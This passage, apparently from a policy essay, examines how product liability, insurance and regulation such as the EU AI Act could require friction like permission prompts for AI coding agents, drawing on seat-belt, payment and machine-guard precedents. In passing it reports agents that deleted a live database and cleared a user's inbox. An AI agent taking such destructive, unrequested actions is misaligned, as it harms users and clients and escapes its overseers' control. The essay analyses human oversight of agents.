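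Bypass mode differs because the vendor supplies the switch. The closest precedent is *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), in which the New York Court of Appeals let a claim against the manufacturer of a forklift with a removable overhead guard go to trial. The court cited evidence that the forklift was "purposefully manufactured to permit its use without the safety guard". Later New York courts have described this exception as covering products made to "permit or encourage" such use. A vendor that documents a bypass flag surely permits it, and Cursor came close to encouraging it when it recommended Run Everything to people who wanted "zero prompts".

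The exception overcomes one defence, but an injured person must still show that the product was not reasonably safe, and a removable guard can be a sensible design. According to a dissent in the lower court's ruling, also called *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*, the employer had removed the guards from two of its eight forklifts so that the forklifts could enter trucks, and prohibited using those two elsewhere. Pablo Lopez was using one of them to fetch a pallet from a high stack, as instructed, when a roll of paper fell on his head.

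Bypass mode, too, is reasonable in a disposable container and dangerous on a laptop that holds the password to a live database. Lopez argued that the manufacturer should have added an interlock to stop the forks from rising above the driver's head while the guard was off. An agent vendor could similarly prevent bypass mode from starting outside a sandbox, or turn it off when the agent reaches a live system. The dissenting judge thought New York law did not require a backup like the interlock, but noted that New Jersey law could when a machine's normal operation often requires workers to remove its guard.

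### When the guard itself wears out

An owner's decision to remove a guard also protects the manufacturer less from liability if the guard was badly designed. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (New York Court of Appeals, 2014), a farmer had bought a post-hole digger with a plastic shield over its rotating parts. The shield kept hitting the ground and breaking, and he eventually threw it away. A replacement cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit, but he expected it to break again. He later lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm when her jacket caught in it.

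The jury awarded about $8.8 million and put 67% of the fault on the companies that made and sold the digger. The court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the farmer had discarded a shield that no longer worked, whereas Robinson's employer had disabled a working one. It also noted that the manufacturer knew the shield could hit the ground and had never tested whether it would survive the impact.

A lawyer could argue that frequent permission prompts wear out in the same way. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so a user who switches prompts off after that many gives up very little protection. The argument's weakness is that the shield physically broke, while a prompt can still protect anyone who reads it. A court might well decide that an impatient developer is more like Robinson's employer than the farmer. Even so, the argument would give vendors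 a reason to design prompts that people keep on, and to test them.

### What a warning has to say

Vendors of bypass modes can point to their prominent warnings. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals decided that a manufacturer may be liable for failing to warn about the removal of a guard even when it is not liable for the machine's design. It reasoned that manufacturers cannot design against everything owners may later do to a machine, but that they have less excuse for failing to warn.

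*Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999) describes how Luis Liriano, 17, lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder after a week of working at a grocery store. His employer had removed a guard that the manufacturer, Hobart, had riveted on, and no label warned against using the grinder without it. Hobart argued that the danger of putting a hand in a meat grinder was obvious. A federal appeals court replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the job, as a sign on a steep road can direct drivers to a flatter one.

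By this standard, "dangerously" in the name of a flag is an incomplete warning, because it leaves out the fact that the user can get nearly the same speed from automated review or a sandbox. The people who most need the warning may also never see it. Claude Code saves the user's acceptance, so an employee who inherits a colleague's configured machine could be in much the same position as Liriano. A client whose data the agent deletes isn't shown the warning either.

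A manufacturer that loses a warning claim may still pay little. The jury put 5% of the fault on Hobart and 95% on the employer, and a second jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano himself. If each party paid only its own share, Hobart would pay about 3% of the damages. The vendor in the example would need to face a share of at least a twelfth to keep its prompts, which is well above Hobart's 3% and well below the 67% in the post-hole case. Claims about design could therefore change vendors' behaviour much more than claims about warnings.

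### When the buyer declines the safety feature

A vendor might reply that a customer who knows the risks is better placed to decide. The New York Court of Appeals accepted a version of this argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). Thomas Built Buses offered an optional alarm that sounded when a school bus reversed. The president of a bus company turned it down because "it screams", the bus yard was in a residential area, and neighbours already complained about noise. He told drivers to sound the horn instead. One of the new buses reversed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver, and injured her severely.

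The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for leaving out the alarm. Its test for this defence has three conditions. The buyer must know the product thoroughly and know that the safety feature is available. The product must have normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature. And the buyer must be able to weigh the feature's benefits and risks for the use it plans.

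A company that runs agents only in isolated containers, and knowingly turns off prompts there, meets all three conditions fairly easily. Someone who copies a command from an internet forum onto a family computer may meet only the second. Knowledge matters in practice. New York courts left the defence in doubt in a later case where a truck buyer "didn't know" he could have had a reversing alarm.

The person who decides whether to buy a safety feature is often not the person who gets hurt. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader with an open cab, and a tree came through the front and killed him. The rental company had not bought an optional door that cost $800 to $1,000. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* (2019), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that the defence could apply even though the buyer had rented the loader out, and ordered a new trial. It noted that the bus company's substitute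 precaution had also failed, since Scarangella heard no horn, but that this had not made the bus manufacturer liable. A dissenting judge objected that the renter was the person who needed to know about the door.

The same objection applies when a freelancer turns off an agent's prompts while working on a client's database. New York's test depends on whether the freelancer could weigh the risk, not on whether the client agreed to it. The defence could therefore excuse the vendor in cases where the user has the least reason to be careful.

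Three further differences limit what these cases can tell us about agents:

- New York judges a machine as it was at the time of sale, but an agent vendor can change its product every week and can see how many sessions start in bypass mode. It would have trouble arguing that the product had left its control.
- The victims in these cases suffered bodily injuries. American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, and have not settled whether software counts as a product or deleted data as damaged property.
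- A metal gate stops a hand whether or not anyone is paying attention, while a prompt may not stop anything.

The last of these makes it hard to prove that a missing prompt caused the loss. An injured person normally has to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, a vendor can argue that this user would probably have pressed "allow" too. That argument would fail if the missing prompt were one that stated the consequences, since volunteers caught 76% of violations with such a prompt. This standard of proof therefore gives vendors no reason to supply a prompt that works less than half the time, even if it would prevent thousands of losses across all users.

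The federal court in Liriano's case was more generous to him, letting the jury infer that a warning would have prevented the accident and leaving Hobart to prove otherwise. An agent vendor in Hobart's position could use published experiments on approval fatigue as its proof.

### What European law will cover

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes several of these obstacles. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Less than four months before that date, the law firm found that only three of the 27 member states had finished writing the directive into national law.

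A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. A rival's safer product does not prove a defect, so an agent with an approval button would not be defective merely because a rival's agent makes users type a confirmation. But a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's "lack of concentration". A user who approves the fortieth prompt without reading it shows the same lack of concentration.

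The directive also treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. It bars contract terms that limit liability. A court should presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology's complexity would make proving it extremely difficult.

None of this makes bypass mode defective in itself. Courts will consider how the vendor presents a product and whom it is meant for, and the public may not expect much protection from a mode that professional developers have to switch on by typing "dangerously". A court can also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was negligent. But someone else's carelessness does not reduce what the vendor owes. If a defect caused a visitor's agent to wipe a family's computer, the vendor could not reduce the family's compensation by blaming the visitor.

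The main limit is the kind of loss for which people can claim.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Family photos destroyed on a home computer | Yes |
| The same photos, restored from a free backup | No, because there is no material loss |
| A company's customer database destroyed | No, because only natural persons can claim |
| A freelancer's files, used for both work and private life | No, because data used for work is excluded |
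| Money paid to the wrong person | Not by itself, because it is a purely financial loss |
| Medical records sent to a stranger | Not by itself, though data protection law may help |

The directive therefore mostly protects people's own files, where friction is easiest to criticize as paternalistic. It excludes most harm to employers and clients, who have the strongest claim to protection when someone else chooses bypass mode. Nearly all the losses that made the news, such as PocketOS's three months of customer data, fall outside it.

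It also exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If liability led commercial vendors to add prompts, some users would probably move to free agents that have no manufacturer to sue.

### American statutes and vendors' contracts

One American law already rewards friction directly. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, covers mistakes people make when dealing with another party's automated system. Suppose a shopper means to order one lamp, types 11, and the shop's system accepts the order without giving the shopper a chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper can cancel if they promptly tell the shop, follow reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and have not benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right by contract. It can protect its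 sales by showing a confirmation screen, as the official commentary suggests.

Section 10 protects someone much less when their own agent makes the mistake. It covers an individual's error in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, so a shopper whose own agent orders 11 lamps from a website does not clearly qualify. It also covers only transactions, which leaves out deleted branches and databases. The shop only has to provide an opportunity to correct the error, so a confirmation screen that everyone clicks through would satisfy the law as well as one that people read.

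California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new duty to supply safeguards, however, and a vendor can still argue that its product did not cause the loss or that the user was at fault for choosing bypass mode.

Contracts are a larger obstacle for customers. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 limit its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Someone who pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, or 0.24% of the value of a $1 million database. A client who never agreed to the terms is not bound by them, but would have to rely on the law on financial loss, which is uncertain. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025 over a shopping agent, will not settle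 these points, because it concerns the agent's access to Amazon's site rather than a user's losses.

### What insurers could demand

A company that expects to pay for accidents may buy insurance, and its insurer may then insist on precautions. As ransomware claims rose around 2020, cyber insurers began asking applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, and many refused to cover those that did not. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to give up its cover. Software platforms were also requiring multi-factor authentication, so insurers were not solely responsible for its spread.

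An insurer could similarly ask whether a company's managed settings require confirmation before an agent deletes shared data. At a company with 100 developers like the one in the example, the average loss would be $200,000 a year. Three prompts a day would take $14,700 of the developers' time and prevent between $27,200 and $120,000 of damage, depending on whether they catch 13.6% or 60% of disasters. A discount of $20,000 would therefore suit both the company and the insurer even at the lower rate. The insurer can check that the prompts are on, but it has no easy way to tell whether the developers read them.

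Some insurers have so far preferred not to cover the risks of AI. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. An exclusion leaves the company using the agents with the whole loss, which gives it a reason to be careful, but then no insurer has a financial interest in how the company sets them up.

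*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance by itself tends to make people less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Insurers can counteract this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging more for riskier behaviour, inspecting precautions, and refusing claims from customers who break the policy's terms. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than the loss of care causes.

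According to Trout, insurers can help most when a company's incentives are already distorted, for example because it is too poor to pay for the damage it causes, or because competition or overconfidence leads it to take too little care. Whether they do help depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Insurers rushing to win customers can charge and check too little.

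Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds much less potential for insurance to reduce small risks and product accidents, because the market already gives firms some reason to prevent those. Deleted files and databases are mostly small risks by this standard. For the AI industry, Trout proposes only that a few major developers be required to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. That might improve their sandboxes and testing, but it would give nobody a reason to make agents ask users before deleting a branch.

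Small firms are a possible exception. A freelancer who destroys a client's $1 million database probably cannot pay for it, so they have too little reason to keep confirmation prompts on. A client could refuse to hire freelancers without insurance, and the insurer could require confirmation for actions on clients' systems. This would need no new law, but insurers would have to be willing to cover agents.

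### Prompts that only shift the blame

Liability could also make friction worse. A click on "allow" leaves a record that the user approved the action, and a vendor may value that record more than giving the user a chance to say no. If approval frees the vendor from liability, the vendor gains by asking about everything, even if no one reads the prompts.

The table applies this to the developer who faces an average loss of $2,000 a year. It compares what a vendor would owe if the user's approval of an action excused the vendor from liability with what it would owe if approval made no difference. It assumes that prompts cover every dangerous action and that the vendor pays the full loss whenever it is liable.

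| Safeguard | Damage prevented | Damage that remains | Vendor pays if approval excuses it | Vendor pays if approval does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts a day, 13.6% caught | $272 | $1,728 | $0 | $1,728 |
| 3 prompts a day, 60% caught | $1,200 | $800 | $0 | $800 |
| Automated review, 89% caught | $1,780 | $220 | $220 | $220 |

If a user's approval excuses the vendor from liability, the vendor pays damages only when it uses automated review, even though that safeguard prevents the most harm. The vendor also has no reason to prefer three good prompts to 60 bad ones, except that customers dislike the 60. If approval does not excuse the vendor, it saves $1,508 a year per developer by replacing the 60 prompts with automated review, and then has a reason to add any prompt that catches what the automated review misses.

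Product law has produced empty safeguards before. Bowbeer and Killoran complain that the ruling for Liriano encourages manufacturers to put warnings about obvious dangers on everything. Bowbeer had an interest in the matter as a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, but the case supports the complaint. Liriano could not read English, and the court did not discuss whether a label would therefore have failed to help him. Hobart might have escaped liability by attaching a sticker that Liriano could not read. Insurance can have the same effect. Trout notes that critics have found insurers encouraging customers to do "box-checking exercises" to avoid liability.

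The objection is strong against any rule that treats a click as consent, including section 10's rule about confirmation screens. It is weaker against the European Union's directive, under which courts should expect users to lose concentration at times and a warning does not excuse a defect. It is also weaker in New York, where courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer design, so they could consider whether a prompt works.

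To do so, courts would need evidence of how people respond to a vendor's prompts, and the vendor usually has it. Anthropic published its testers' poor results, but if such figures can lose a vendor a lawsuit, other vendors may prefer not to run the experiment. The directive partly addresses this by letting courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and telling them to presume that the product is defective if the manufacturer refuses. But a court can only order a vendor to hand over what it knows or can compile from its records, and a vendor that has never tested its users with a planted dangerous command may not know how many would approve it.

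## Can regulation require friction that users dislike?

A court can make a vendor pay only after someone has suffered a loss, but a regulator can act earlier by requiring every vendor to include the same friction. No vendor would then lose customers to a rival without it, which would, in theory, solve the problem in the payoff table for two competing vendors. Governments have required friction in cars, card payments, websites and factory machines, with very different results.

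### Cars that would not start

In the early 1970s, few Americans wore seat belts. From January 1972, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars to have either automatic protection, such as air bags, or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all manufacturers chose the light and buzzer. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind the seat.

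NHTSA then required an ignition interlock on 1974 models without automatic protection. The engine would start only if the people in front sat down before pulling out or fastening their belts, which defeated both tricks.

The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) collects the studies of how the interlock affected belt use. Observers in six urban areas found drivers wearing belts in 59% of 1974 cars with the interlock, compared with 28% of 1973 cars with the buzzer. A study of 19 cities found 67% and 28%. Few of the designs discussed so far have changed behaviour as much.

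The increase did not last, because many owners disconnected the interlock or found a way around it. Others complained to Congress, which in 1974 banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. In a later NHTSA survey, reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, overall belt use was about 20%, down from 25% three years earlier.

NHTSA had tested the interlock before requiring it, but only on rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and on about 50% with a buzzer, a difference that could have been due to chance. People rarely tamper with a car they will soon return, but a third of these drivers warned that they would disconnect the system in a car of their own. A vendor that tests a prompt on paid testers could make a similar mistake, since testers have no reason to look for a way to turn it off.

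The interlock also stopped people at an awkward moment. According to the Transportation Research Board, most drivers buckle up after starting the engine, but a car with an interlock could not idle until the driver had buckled up. In a much later survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, only 32% of people favoured an ignition interlock, but about 80% found it acceptable for a car to start but not shift into gear. Both designs make the driver wear a belt, but the second stops the driver only when the car is about to move, which is when the danger begins. An agent that lets users work freely and stops only before deleting something has the same advantage over one that asks about every command.

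Seat belt use eventually rose through laws that applied to drivers rather than cars. New York passed the first in 1984, and by 1992 most states had such a law. Observed use rose from 14% to 62% over those eight years. A similar law for developers who use AI agents would be harder to enforce, because police can see whether a driver is wearing a belt but nobody can see whether a developer has read a prompt.

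### Payments that need a second proof

The Reserve Bank of India has required a second proof of identity for online card payments since August 2009, typically a password or a code sent to the customer's phone. Companies soon avoided the rule by routing payments through foreign processors, which did not have to ask for this proof, even when both the customer and the service were in India. Uber did this, and its passengers could leave the car without thinking about the fare.

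Local taxi companies that followed the rule offered a less convenient service. In August 2014, the Reserve Bank of India said that such routing broke its rules and gave companies until the end of October to stop. Uber stayed in India and began taking payment through Paytm, a prepaid wallet. Customers proved their identity when they topped up the wallet, and could then pay for rides without entering a code until the money ran out.

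India has since relaxed the rule for subscriptions, where it caused the most trouble. Customers now authenticate once, and later payments of up to 15,000 rupees usually go through with only a notice beforehand. The basic requirement remains, and it has not stopped Indians from paying electronically. UPI, the country's instant payment system, normally requires a PIN, and it passed 20 billion transactions a month in August 2025.

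The European Union's version, strong customer authentication, became law in September 2019, though regulators gave online shops until the end of 2020 to adapt. A customer must supply two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, or a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to the exact amount and recipient, and it is void if either changes.

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud took about 0.03% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023. The rate was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where a second proof of identity (strong authentication) may not be required. That gap probably overstates the effect of the second proof, because distant merchants may be riskier anyway. In a 2025 report, the two institutions estimated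 that fraud across all types of payment rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. They still judged strong authentication effective, but warned that criminals increasingly trick customers into approving payments themselves. Strong authentication stops a thief who has only the card number, but does much less to protect a customer who approves the wrong payment, which is the mistake an agent's permission prompt is supposed to prevent.

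### Cookie banners

Since about 2011, European law has required websites to get visitors' consent before storing most tracking files, called cookies, on their devices. Websites responded with consent banners, and visitors learned to click whatever made the banners disappear. Websites designed the banners so that this was usually the "accept" button.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British sites that used the most popular consent tools. Only 11.8% met the minimum legal requirements the team checked, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance. In a small experiment, moving the "reject" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

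Enforcement made cookies easier to refuse on some banners. In January 2022, the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. The banners remained, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people set their preferences once, in the browser.

These banners failed partly because the companies that had to ask the question wanted users to say yes. Agent vendors have a similar incentive, since a user who clicks "allow" gets the work done and stays happy with the product. A vendor could comply with a rule requiring a prompt while making the "allow" button large and the consequences hard to find.

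### Machine guards and the reasons people defeat them

People often tamper with machine guards, even though workers could lose a hand and so have even more reason than website visitors to take a guard seriously. In 2006 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published a survey of the metalworking industry estimating that people had tampered with about 37% of protective devices, permanently or from time to time. It attributed about a quarter of accidents at machines to such tampering. The law on who pays when an employer removes a guard had evidently not stopped the practice.

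The international standard ISO 14119, which covers the switches that stop a machine when its guard is open, treats tampering as a design problem. The designer lists the tasks people do with the machine, including setting up, clearing jams and cleaning. For each task, the designer asks whether it can be done with the guard in place and what a worker would gain by defeating the guard, such as speed, a better view or fewer interruptions. If there is an incentive to defeat the guard, the designer first tries to remove that incentive, for example by adding a slow mode for setting up the machine. The designer makes the guard harder to defeat only if some incentive remains, using hidden switches, coded magnets or screws that cannot be undone.

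This method is easy to apply to agents. A developer who runs tests all day gains a lot by switching off prompts about them, so the vendor should run tests in a sandbox without asking. Switching off the prompt about deleting shared branches would save the same developer only a few seconds a week. Once the other prompts are gone, the vendor can make this one hard to remove, and few people will have a reason to try. A regulator that locked sixty prompts a day in place before the unnecessary ones were removed would repeat the mistake of the interlock.

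### Why card checks lasted

The table compares the four precedents with the prompts in a coding agent.

| Friction | How often people meet it | Benefit they can see | Does it bind all rivals? | How people get around it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition interlock | At every start | Little, unless they crash | Yes, for new cars without automatic protection | Disconnecting it once | Banned in about a year |
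| Card authentication | At many online purchases | Some, since it protects their money | Yes, once India stopped foreign routing | With difficulty, because the bank refuses the payment | Lasted |
| Cookie banners | On most new websites | Almost none | Yes, in law | Clicking "accept" | Lasted, but protects few people |
| Machine guards | Throughout a shift | Little, until an accident | Yes, for new machines | Bridging a switch or removing the guard | Often defeated |
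| Prompts in a coding agent | Up to dozens of times a day | Little, until an accident | No | Changing mode, or clicking "allow" | Often switched off or approved unread |

Applying the rule to every company mattered in India, where one company had gained an advantage by avoiding the code. But that can't explain why these outcomes differed, because the interlock and cookie banner rules also applied to everyone. How often people face the friction and whether they can see its benefit explain the differences better, though imperfectly, since people pay by card often and most never see the fraud that a code prevents.

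The clearest difference is who controls the check. Drivers and factories own the car or machine, so they can remove its safety device whenever they like, but a customer who dislikes a payment check can't disable it because it runs on the bank's computers. The payment check, like a required login, also protects people who complete it out of habit, which a cookie banner or permission prompt does not.

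Four cases are too few to prove this, and they come from different countries and decades. But they suggest that a rule requiring prompts inside the agent would be easy to evade, because users control the computer and can alter the software that runs on it. A rule for the services that agents act on, such as banks and code hosts, would be much harder to evade. It could cover payments and shared code branches, but not a folder of photographs on a user's laptop.

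### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law requiring people to oversee AI, places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

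Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer therefore can't satisfy the Act by letting whoever is at the keyboard click "allow". Someone using an agent for purely private purposes has no such duty.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act does not define "agent". How the Act applies to an agent depends on the agent's intended use and whom it affects.

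| What the agent does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Screens and ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Assesses whether a person is creditworthy | Yes |
| Answers customers and processes refunds | Not usually, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Processes invoices and triggers payments | Not usually |
| Writes code, runs commands and deploys software | Not as such |

Most of the accidents described so far involved agents in the last row. Replit's agent was not doing anything that the Act classes as high-risk when it deleted a live database, and the same is probably true of the agent that cleared Summer Yue's inbox. Articles 14 and 26 are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and they protect people's files only incidentally.

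The Act might apply to more agents than the table suggests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements suggested otherwise. An office agent promoted for "any task", including sorting job applications, could therefore fall under Article 14, though a tool sold only for programming probably would not. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even in final form.

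A vendor also can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a prompt for human review. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft, high-risk systems must have human oversight, and having it does not lower their legal risk classification. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that the Commission would assess an agent made of several connected systems as a whole.

None of these duties applies yet. For uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, they were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The amendment also softened a duty that already applied to all providers and deployers, who now have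 to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

### Could a prompt approved 97% of the time count as oversight?

Suppose an agent screens job applications and a recruiter has to approve each rejection. Suppose also that the recruiter approves 97% of them, the same rate at which Claude Code's users approved permission prompts in August 2026. Requiring the recruiter's approval would not be paternalistic, because the people at risk are the applicants, not the recruiter.

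A regulator can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the recruiter is overseeing the agent. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 rejections and 10 are wrong. A careful recruiter might block all 10, along with another 20 that were correct. A bored recruiter might block 30 at random, which would catch 0.3 of the wrong ones on average. Both approve 97%, so the regulator would have to know which 30 each recruiter blocked.

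The provider could argue that it has done its part, because Article 14 requires it to enable people to oversee the system "as appropriate and proportionate", and the recruiter has a button for refusing. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the duty more strictly, as requiring a person who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. Even qualified people struggle with this. The paper cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This suggests that Article 26's requirement for competent overseers will not be enough.

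*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company that made a person review everything its agent did would comply with Article 14 on paper but defeat its purpose. It proposes that the agent pause only before actions that a policy marks as high-risk, and show the reviewer what led up to them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also links Article 14 to what a reviewer can inspect and understand. By that standard, a prompt that shows only the name of a script is a poor tool for oversight, whatever share of people approve it.

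A high approval rate is therefore compatible with effective oversight, but a provider would need other evidence that its oversight works. If its own tests found that people caught 13.6% of planted dangers, as in Anthropic's experiment, it would struggle to call the design effective. No court has yet decided what share of dangers people must catch. The right to reverse an output also helps little once an agent has sent an email, which is a good reason to put the check before the action. *Regulating AI Agents* objects more broadly that Article 14 assumes a degree of control that is hard to establish over agents.

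### Singapore and other governments

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends defining "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval" (quoted in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026, the companion report to the *Singapore Consensus*). It gives four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that the user has set.

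Deleting branches from a server can be irreversible, so a request to "clean up old branches" would probably trigger a question under this framework, though it would not under the AI Act. The Singaporean list also fits the extra caution about deletions that developers reported to Salerno's team. But a vendor that ignores the framework faces no penalty, so it does nothing to stop vendors from competing for users by asking fewer questions.

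Bengio and colleagues report that in China, a coalition of major developers has promised to flag critical operations to users as they happen, and a national standards committee has identified the weakening of human oversight as a distinct risk. Neither is a law that requires confirmation. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has asked companies how to secure agents. Anthropic and Perplexity warned it about approval fatigue, and Microsoft argued that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. All three companies sell agents and would presumably rather not prompt users more often, but the experiments on detection largely support them.

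Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision about a person as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A recruiter who approved every rejection without reading it might well fail that test, and the applicants would then be entitled to safeguards such as a human review. The rule covers only significant decisions about people, so it would not apply to a developer who deletes a database.

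### When an agent pays

Payment law comes closest to a binding rule that an agent must stop and ask. If an agent in Europe tries to buy a flight with its user's card, the bank will generally require two proofs of identity from the user, tied to the airline and the price. This meets one of the conditions in *Approve What, Exactly?*, that the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. The user also can't turn the check off in the agent's settings.

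The other condition, that a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, is less certain to be met. A code sent by text message is weak evidence that the user approved if the agent can read the user's messages. A fingerprint on a separate phone is safer. Banks may have to stop using codes sent to customers' inboxes as more people give agents access to them.

The check is also inconvenient when the user is asleep and the price is about to rise. The user can instead approve a mandate in advance, as with a subscription, which lets the merchant collect later payments without a new check. The approval then covers a type of purchase rather than one price, so the user has to trust the agent's judgement within those limits. European law partly makes up for this. If the original approval left the amount open and the charge is higher than the customer could reasonably have expected, the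 customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks, which reduces the need for friction before the purchase.

### The case for friction by law

Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch, who study technology law and harmful speech, make the general case for such rules in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023). They argue that companies remove friction because they value speed and engagement, and that much of the resulting harm falls on other people. More competition would not fix this, because even a perfectly competitive market does not account for harm to outsiders. They wrote mainly about social media and online contracts, but an agent that deletes a client's database is a good example of such harm.

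Their model is the speed bump, which slows drivers by making speed uncomfortable. Studies in many countries have found that it reduces injuries. "No one advocates for speed bumps on all streets," they write, and they accept that bumps delay ambulances. To compare kinds of friction, they ask what causes it, how it affects people, how the design produces it, what it is for, where it applies and who governs it. The last two questions are the most useful for judging permission prompts, because the prompts apply to far too many actions and the vendor and user between them can remove any of them.

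They also give an example of friction that worked. After false rumours on WhatsApp led to lynchings in India, the company restricted how widely people could forward messages that had already been forwarded many times. It reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%. Unlike a prompt, the limit worked on people who gave it no thought. WhatsApp introduced it voluntarily, so a company with a strong enough reason may add friction without a regulator requiring it.

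Much of their article is about the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Many attempts to regulate technology companies have failed because of it. They argue that courts should treat friction requirements like a ban on megaphones at night, which restricts how people speak regardless of what they say. A friction requirement for deleting files would probably raise fewer free speech problems than one for posting messages, though a rule dictating the wording of a warning could raise some.

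### How an interface rule can freeze a bad design

A legislator who requires a particular prompt has to guess which prompt works, and the guess may stay in force for decades. After Congress banned the seat-belt interlock, NHTSA required a warning light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence that anyone had tested this warning before it was required. In a 1976 study of rental cars, 13.1% of drivers wore both belts with the eight-second warning and 12.8% with no warning at all. When safety advocates asked for a better warning in the late 1990s, NHTSA replied that it had no authority to require a longer sound. The original requirement was still in force in 2004.

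An equivalent rule for agents, written in 2025, might have required an "allow" or "deny" prompt before every command. That rule would have kept the design that Anthropic's testers clicked through, and perhaps banned the automated review that caught far more.

Designers can't easily predict which friction will help, either. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people six versions of a chatbot that made them work harder, for example by requiring a prompt of at least 20 words or hiding the answer behind a timer. All six versions took more time and effort and made people feel that the text was more their own. But the same constraint helped some people think and got in the way of others, depending on what they were trying to do. While developing the 20-word rule, Chen and Gero found that people could meet it by repeating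 themselves, so they added a check for repetition, a correction that would take a regulator years. The study involved low-stakes writing, so it supports the objection only indirectly.

Frischmann and Benesch propose that courts refuse to enforce an online contract without evidence that the customer actually thought about its main terms. The design of the speed bump that prompts this thought "could be left open-ended." They also want companies to study the effects of friction and publish the results, because otherwise legislators will be "groping in the dark". But a vendor asked for evidence of thought may well produce a log of clicks, so somebody still has to decide what counts as evidence.

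### Requiring a result instead

A regulator could require a measured result instead of a specific interface. It might plant dangerous actions in test sessions and require the product to stop a certain share of them, leaving the vendor to decide how. The table applies both kinds of rule to the results of Anthropic's experiment, with an invented threshold of 80%.
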